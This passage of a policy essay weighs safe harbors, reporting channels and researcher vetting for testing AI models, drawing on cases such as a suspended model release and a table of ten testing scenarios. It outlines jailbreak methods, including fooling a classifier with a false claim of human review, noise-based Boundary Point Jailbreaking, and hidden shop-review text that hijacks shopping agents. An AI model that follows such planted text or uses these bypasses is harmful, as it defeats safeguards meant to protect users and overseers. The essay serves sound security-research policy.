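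The criticism is a little too strong, since maintainers can apply for the lower tiers. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* also commits $1 billion to subsidized access, training and other help for people who protect essential services, and Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security. But subsidies don't help people who are ineligible for the access they need.

Access also depends on location. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. In an earlier version of its programme page, from October, Anthropic said it considers an organization's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access. It is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

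These concerns are reasonable, because a government that can force a local firm to share its account can get around every check the firm has passed. But honest researchers in those countries are penalized for their government's behavior, and local hospitals and power companies may lose security help. A related problem is that the US government helps review Specialized Access, so a European grid operator that wants the most advanced testing has to satisfy officials who aren't accountable to European voters.

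### Vetting by a public body

The EU has a way of vetting researchers that doesn't leave the decision to the company. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act lets researchers request internal data from the largest online platforms and search engines, to study the risks these pose to society. A national regulator, usually the one where the platform has its European headquarters, decides who qualifies. Among other things, applicants must:

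- belong to a research organization, such as a university
- be independent of commercial interests
- disclose who funds the research
- show that they can keep the data secure and confidential

Researchers must also explain why they need the data and commit to publishing their results free of charge. The platform can ask the regulator to change a request only if the platform doesn't have the data or if access would seriously endanger its security or confidential information. The regulator must let a researcher respond before ending her access.

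The first two criteria would work badly for security professionals, because most of the people these programmes exist to serve would fail both. The hospital's tester would fail both because he works for a business that sells tests, and an independent bounty hunter would fail the first. The criteria suit academics who study the models themselves much better. They resemble the outside approval that Longpre and colleagues proposed for those academics, though Reid Southen would again have been excluded.

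The EU's criteria on funding disclosure and data security are more useful. A company would want to know if a rival was paying for a test, and anyone who stores working exploits on a laptop should be able to protect them. The EU's procedure may be more useful than its criteria, because someone other than the company decides on each application and applicants can respond before they lose access.

The security industry already has outside bodies that could take on some of this work. Anthropic accepts CREST accreditation or FIRST membership as evidence, but it makes the final decision and can withdraw access in its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. A body like CREST could hear complaints from people AI companies reject or remove. It would need to be independent of the firms it accredits, since those firms might prefer that fewer competitors get access.

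Replacing the company altogether with a regulator would be harder to justify. A regulator is unlikely to match Anthropic's two-day target, and a hospital under attack can't wait for a slow review. The risks also differ, since a researcher who misuses platform data can harm people's privacy, while a criminal with GPT-6 Cyber could take over their computers.

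## When is a safe harbor needed, when is reporting enough, and when does neither fit?

The student needs both a safe harbor and a reporting channel, because she broke a company's rules to find a flaw the company should fix. Someone who gets the same forgery instructions by accident needs only the channel. The hospital's penetration tester needs neither, since he isn't testing the chatbot.

### How each mechanism depends on the other

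A useful report is also good evidence against the person who sends it. To help an engineer reproduce the jailbreak, the student should include her exact prompts, the dates and a session identifier. Those details also prove that she broke the usage policy and identify the account to close. If she leaves them out, the engineer may not be able to reproduce the jailbreak. Reporting anonymously doesn't help much, because a company that has her exact prompts can search its logs for them.

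Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that researchers may not feel safe reporting. Probing a model for harmful answers breaks the company's terms of service, and companies often exclude jailbreaks from the reporting channels that offer a safe harbor.

Safe harbors depend on reporting channels too. Most protect only people who report what they find, so testers can't qualify if the company has no working channel. The usual 90 days of confidentiality start with the report, so if nobody reads it, the tester keeps quiet for three months while the flaw stays unfixed.

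Even protected testing achieves little if the findings go to the wrong place. Longpre and colleagues found that many AI researchers didn't know OpenAI and Anthropic had ways to report flaws. Other people post their jailbreaks on social media. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a warning from Anthropic that a malicious researcher could sell jailbreaks on the black market if no legitimate channel pays well.

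A company can offer both mechanisms on one web page without waiting for a new law. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that developers publish explicit permission to test, name channels for reporting a wide range of harms, and promise not to retaliate against people who find vulnerabilities. Companies are more likely to skimp on the reporting channels, which need staff who understand jailbreaks, than on the permission and the promise, which cost very little.

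### Two reports that went wrong

Barton-Cooper emailed xAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak that produced chemical weapon instructions. He had no clear promise of protection, but nobody threatened him. He got an automated reply, which suggests that the company's main failing was that nobody dealt with his report, and a safe harbor wouldn't have changed that.

The report that led to the suspension of Claude Fable 5 had the opposite problem, because it reached powerful people before anyone had agreed how serious it was. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026. Nolan (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with senior officials two days later, after Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards.

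According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take it down, citing a national security threat without giving details. The letter imposing export controls arrived at about 5:30 p.m., and users lost access by about 10 p.m.

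The two sides disagree about what the researchers had found. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which consisted essentially of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak, according to Tom's Hardware. It isn't clear whether Amazon told Anthropic before telling the government. Nolan also mentions officials' concerns about unauthorized Chinese access, so the jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order.

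Amazon hardly needed a safe harbor, since it has plenty of lawyers and has invested billions in Anthropic. It lacked an agreed place to send a hacking jailbreak, where someone would grade it. Anthropic had an email address for jailbreaks, but it opened its programme for Fable 5 jailbreaks only afterwards, when it also announced a team to monitor its main submission channels around the clock.

A month earlier, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had warned about this sort of confusion. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that information sharing, incident reporting and incident response are different tools, and that mixing them up produces mechanisms that suit none of their purposes. If Anthropic's account is right, officials responded to a minor finding as if it were an emergency.

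*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency run a permanent process for handling jailbreaks. The two agencies would take in reports, reproduce each attack, try it on other companies' models, rate the risk, inform the rest of the government and authorize public disclosure. Trying the attack on other models might have prevented the crisis, since according to Anthropic weaker models could do the same. The power to authorize disclosure is a bad idea if it applies to independent researchers. These researchers already complain that companies can veto publication, and this would give the government a veto as well.

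### Five questions to ask before testing

A tester can work out what she needs by asking these questions in order.

1. Is the test lawful at all? If it clearly isn't, she should stop, because a company can't waive a criminal ban. Only the state can authorize such a test. If the law is merely unclear, as it is for many tests of AI agents, written authorization from the system's owner helps a lot.

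2. Do the terms forbid it? If they don't, reporting is usually enough. If they do, she needs a legal safe harbor that waives them. Many policies leave her guessing. *Abuse risks are often inherent to product features* (2026), a poster about 264 AI companies, puts those whose policies don't mention AI vulnerabilities in a group of their own, between the companies that welcome such reports and those that exclude them or have no channel. A tester facing a silent policy should ask in writing, and shouldn't treat a lack of reply as permission.

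3. Does the test need many attempts or a lasting account? Someone who has already found and recorded a flaw can still report it after losing her account. Someone halfway through a long study can't finish it, so she needs a technical safe harbor more than a promise not to sue.

4. Can someone fix the flaw, and does it affect several developers? If one company can fix it, she should report it there. If several have the same flaw, she should use a coordinator such as CERT and avoid any confidentiality agreement that stops her from warning the others. If nobody can fix it soon, a private report achieves less, and there is a stronger case for warning the public.

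5. Would publishing the details help attackers? If not, she can publish soon after telling the company. If so, she should hold back the method. For the few subjects where a single answer could do great harm, she should test only by invitation.

Developers in the Frontier Model Forum can warn one another under an agreement dating from March 2025. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, they may share information including attack vectors and dangerous capabilities. But a tester can't rely on this agreement to spread her finding. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to publish how much they use it, which would at least let outsiders judge whether it works.

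The answer to the fifth question can change over time. In its draft severity scale, Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today every security scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak gets the lowest rating. A researcher who held back details two years ago may be able to publish them now.

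The student's test is probably lawful, but the terms forbid it, and she needs about 40 attempts to measure how often her method works. She therefore needs both kinds of safe harbor while she tests. Because the flaw affects at least two companies, she also needs a coordinator afterwards. Her method would give forgers some help, so she should publish the general finding first and the prompts later, if at all.

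### Ten cases

| Case | What fits | Why | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A website bug | A security bounty with a standard safe harbor | Companies designed both for bugs like this, and can usually fix them | The tester goes further than proof requires, or strays out of scope |
| A flaw a user meets by accident | Reporting alone | She broke no rule to find it | She can't find the channel, or a filter flags her account |
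| A large bias audit | A technical safe harbor, then a report and open publication | It takes thousands of prompts, and the results don't help attackers | The company suspends the account halfway, or no team there owns the problem |
| A universal jailbreak on biological threats | An invited programme, with an open form for uninvited finders | A single full answer could do great harm | A confidentiality agreement stops her from warning other developers |
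| An agent hijacked by text on a page the tester doesn't own | Reports to the agent's developer and the page's owner; a safe harbor for tests on her own copy | The developer can't authorize changes to someone else's page | Text she plants hijacks strangers' agents |
| Personal data extracted from a model | A safe harbor and an immediate private report | The test may break the terms, and the data belongs to somebody else | She keeps copies, or the company says the model made the data up |
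| Possible child abuse images | Neither; the authorities, or testing that the state has authorized | No company can waive the criminal law | She saves or forwards the images, or the developer never learns of the flaw |
| A model with downloadable weights | Reporting alone, if she tests on her own computer | She has no account to lose | Old copies keep the flaw after a fix |
| An unreleased model tested under contract | The contract | It can settle access, protection and reporting together | The company picks friendly testers or blocks publication |
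| A penetration tester who wants help with a client's system | Verified access and the client's written permission | The model is his tool, not his target | The model refuses halfway through the job |

A user who finds a flaw by accident can become a tester within minutes. Suppose she asks a chatbot about her own medicine and it gives her dangerous information she didn't ask for. She has done nothing wrong, but she may be breaking the company's terms if she then rewords the question to see what else it will say. The safest course is to report the first answer and let the company investigate. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* gives ordinary users one email address for safety issues and jailbreaks, which is much easier for them than choosing between bounty programs.

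A promise not to sue can be almost useless by itself, as in the bias audit. Suppose a chatbot gives bad medical advice 10% of the time in English and 15% of the time in Yoruba. An auditor needs nearly 700 questions in each language to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Comparing 20 languages would take nearly 14,000 questions. Nobody is likely to sue her for that, but automated systems may well slow down or suspend an account that sends so many questions.

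She also needs the model to stay the same until she finishes. If the company updates it after she has tested ten languages, she can't fairly compare those results with the results for the other ten. Longpre and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers often need continued access to a fixed version. A company that wants good audits should offer one and confirm that it is the version the public used.

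Someone who finds a universal jailbreak for questions about biological threats should stop at the first convincing answer and leave the company's experts to check whether the instructions work. If she found it without an invitation, she can still apply to a programme, but she may have to sign an agreement not to discuss what she already knows. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want these agreements to let researchers tell governments and other affected developers. Until they do, she might be better off sending the jailbreak to every affected company she can reach before signing anything.

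When text on a web page hijacks AI agents, what a tester should do depends largely on who put it there. Suppose she notices hidden text in a shopping site's reviews that makes agents buy the wrong product. She only needs to report it to the agent's developer and the shop. To test whether such an attack would work, she should copy the page to her own server and send her own agent there. Posting the text on the real site could make other people's agents spend their owners' money, and the AI company's safe harbor wouldn't bind the shop.

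She may also worry about what the shop will do when it learns of her report. GitHub, like Microsoft, gives a third party details of a flaw only after that party promises not to take legal action, and it tells the researcher first. Other AI developers should do the same, because agents constantly use other people's websites.

A tester who finds personal data in a model's output has to balance proving the flaw against respecting privacy. One real record proves that the model can leak data, but not how often it does. She also can't be sure the record is real without looking the person up, which would intrude further on their privacy. She can avoid most of this by sending the company her session identifier, deleting her copy and letting its staff check the record. To measure how often the model leaks data, she can look for her own data or that of volunteers.

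Of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on child abuse images. A tester who comes across a possible child abuse image should stop testing at once, contact the authorities and get legal advice. She can still tell the developer that its safeguards failed, but only in general terms.

Downloadable models are easy to test, which may distort research. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues found that most of the research focused on OpenAI's models and Meta's downloadable Llama models. Results from a bare model may not apply to a commercial chatbot that adds filters. Testers should also read the license. Llama 2's license ended a user's access if the model's outputs were involved in intellectual property litigation, so an artist in Southen's position could have lost access to the model by suing over what it copied.

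Developers can't recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded. A tester should therefore report a serious flaw to the developer and to the companies that host the model or build products on it. Those companies can add their own filters even if the model never changes.

A safe harbor doesn't help a hospital's penetration tester, because a model can refuse his requests even if its developer has promised not to punish him for making them. When Anthropic relaunched Fable 5 in July, it expected to block penetration testing until it had better ways to restrict access to trusted people. Verified access addresses that problem, but he still needs the hospital's written permission, which the AI company can't give.

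### Whether protection should come first

Security firms and academics often say that protection must come first. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* calls it "a necessary first step" for any disclosure, bounty or AI testing programme. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) says it should be a top priority for policymakers, because it would increase the scale, diversity and independence of testing. Neither source is neutral, since HackerOne sells these programmes and the Stanford brief summarizes a 2024 proposal by Longpre and colleagues, several of whom also wrote the brief.

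The argument for a safe harbor is still a good one. Honest researchers mostly try to follow a company's terms, so a ban on testing discourages the people who would report a flaw from looking for it. It doesn't deter criminals, who ignore the terms and would exploit the flaw. Outsiders also look in places that a company's own staff may neglect. Longpre and colleagues point to attacks that use languages with little training data, which outside researchers found after release.

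Ilona Cohen of HackerOne told CyberScoop that companies are deploying AI faster than legal frameworks can adapt, so everyone is at risk if people are reluctant to test it. That seems right, and promising not to sue is a very easy way for companies to reduce that reluctance.

The main objection to safe harbors is that protecting researchers doesn't fix anything. In the xAI and Fable 5 cases, the researchers tested without protection, and the trouble began when they reported their findings. But cases like these will always make protection look less important than it is, because people who were too worried to test had nothing to report.

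A company that has neither a safe harbor nor a reporting channel should publish the safe harbor first, because it can do so this week. It still needs the reporting channel, since a safe harbor doesn't help a user who found a flaw by accident, and it doesn't help the public until somebody reads the reports.

### Who should test the most dangerous capabilities

OpenAI and Anthropic invite testers to look for jailbreaks related to biological threats under confidentiality. The best argument for this approach is that invited testers can have access that would be dangerous to give everyone.

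According to *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), Anthropic gave the two government institutes early versions of its safeguards, models with no protection at all, lists of prohibited requests, and live scores from the classifiers meant to block dangerous text. The testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against increasingly strong defenses. If Anthropic published all this, attackers could do the same.

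With this access, the institutes found that they could get past an early classifier by falsely claiming that a human had reviewed the text. They also built a universal jailbreak that led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of only blocking that attack. This is Anthropic's own account of a voluntary partnership, so it probably leaves out any disagreements, but the findings are specific enough to be convincing.

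Some tests are also better kept off ordinary accounts. CNAS describes Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a method the UK institute developed in February 2026. The tester starts with a large batch of harmful prompts that the model refuses. She adds random noise until some get through, then gradually removes the noise while improving the attack. To the developer, this would look just like a determined attacker at work, so it makes sense to arrange such a test in advance.

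But that method needs no inside access, so criminals can use it too. Many attacks are also much simpler. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques. Keeping testers' findings confidential does little to hide methods like these.

Invited testers can also miss things. Before Fable 5's release, the US government, the UK institute, private organizations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. Amazon's researchers got past them within two days of release. Anthropic considers that bypass minor and had warned that people would find some, so the earlier testing didn't necessarily fail at its main purpose, but it wasn't a substitute for letting more people try.

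CyberScoop reports that OpenAI chooses the members of its red-teaming network, commissions their work and decides who gets each project, and that some members may work as little as five to ten hours a year. Even if they are all excellent researchers, the public can't tell whom OpenAI left out or what it chose not to test.

Developers are right to require invitations for testing on biological weapons and a few similar subjects, where an honest tester could cause a disaster by losing her notes. They have a much weaker case for requiring invitations to test for other jailbreaks, which make up most of what outsiders find. Anthropic says that public bounties bring in many varied reports while expert teams find subtler flaws, so it has little reason to choose only one.

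Invitation-only testing also needs a way for uninvited people to report what they find. They should not have to sign a confidentiality agreement, and the company should promise not to punish them for the report or the testing that led to it, as long as they stopped testing once they had proof. Anthropic's programme for Fable 5 hacking jailbreaks already accepts reports without such an agreement, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want Anthropic to open a similar channel for biological threats.
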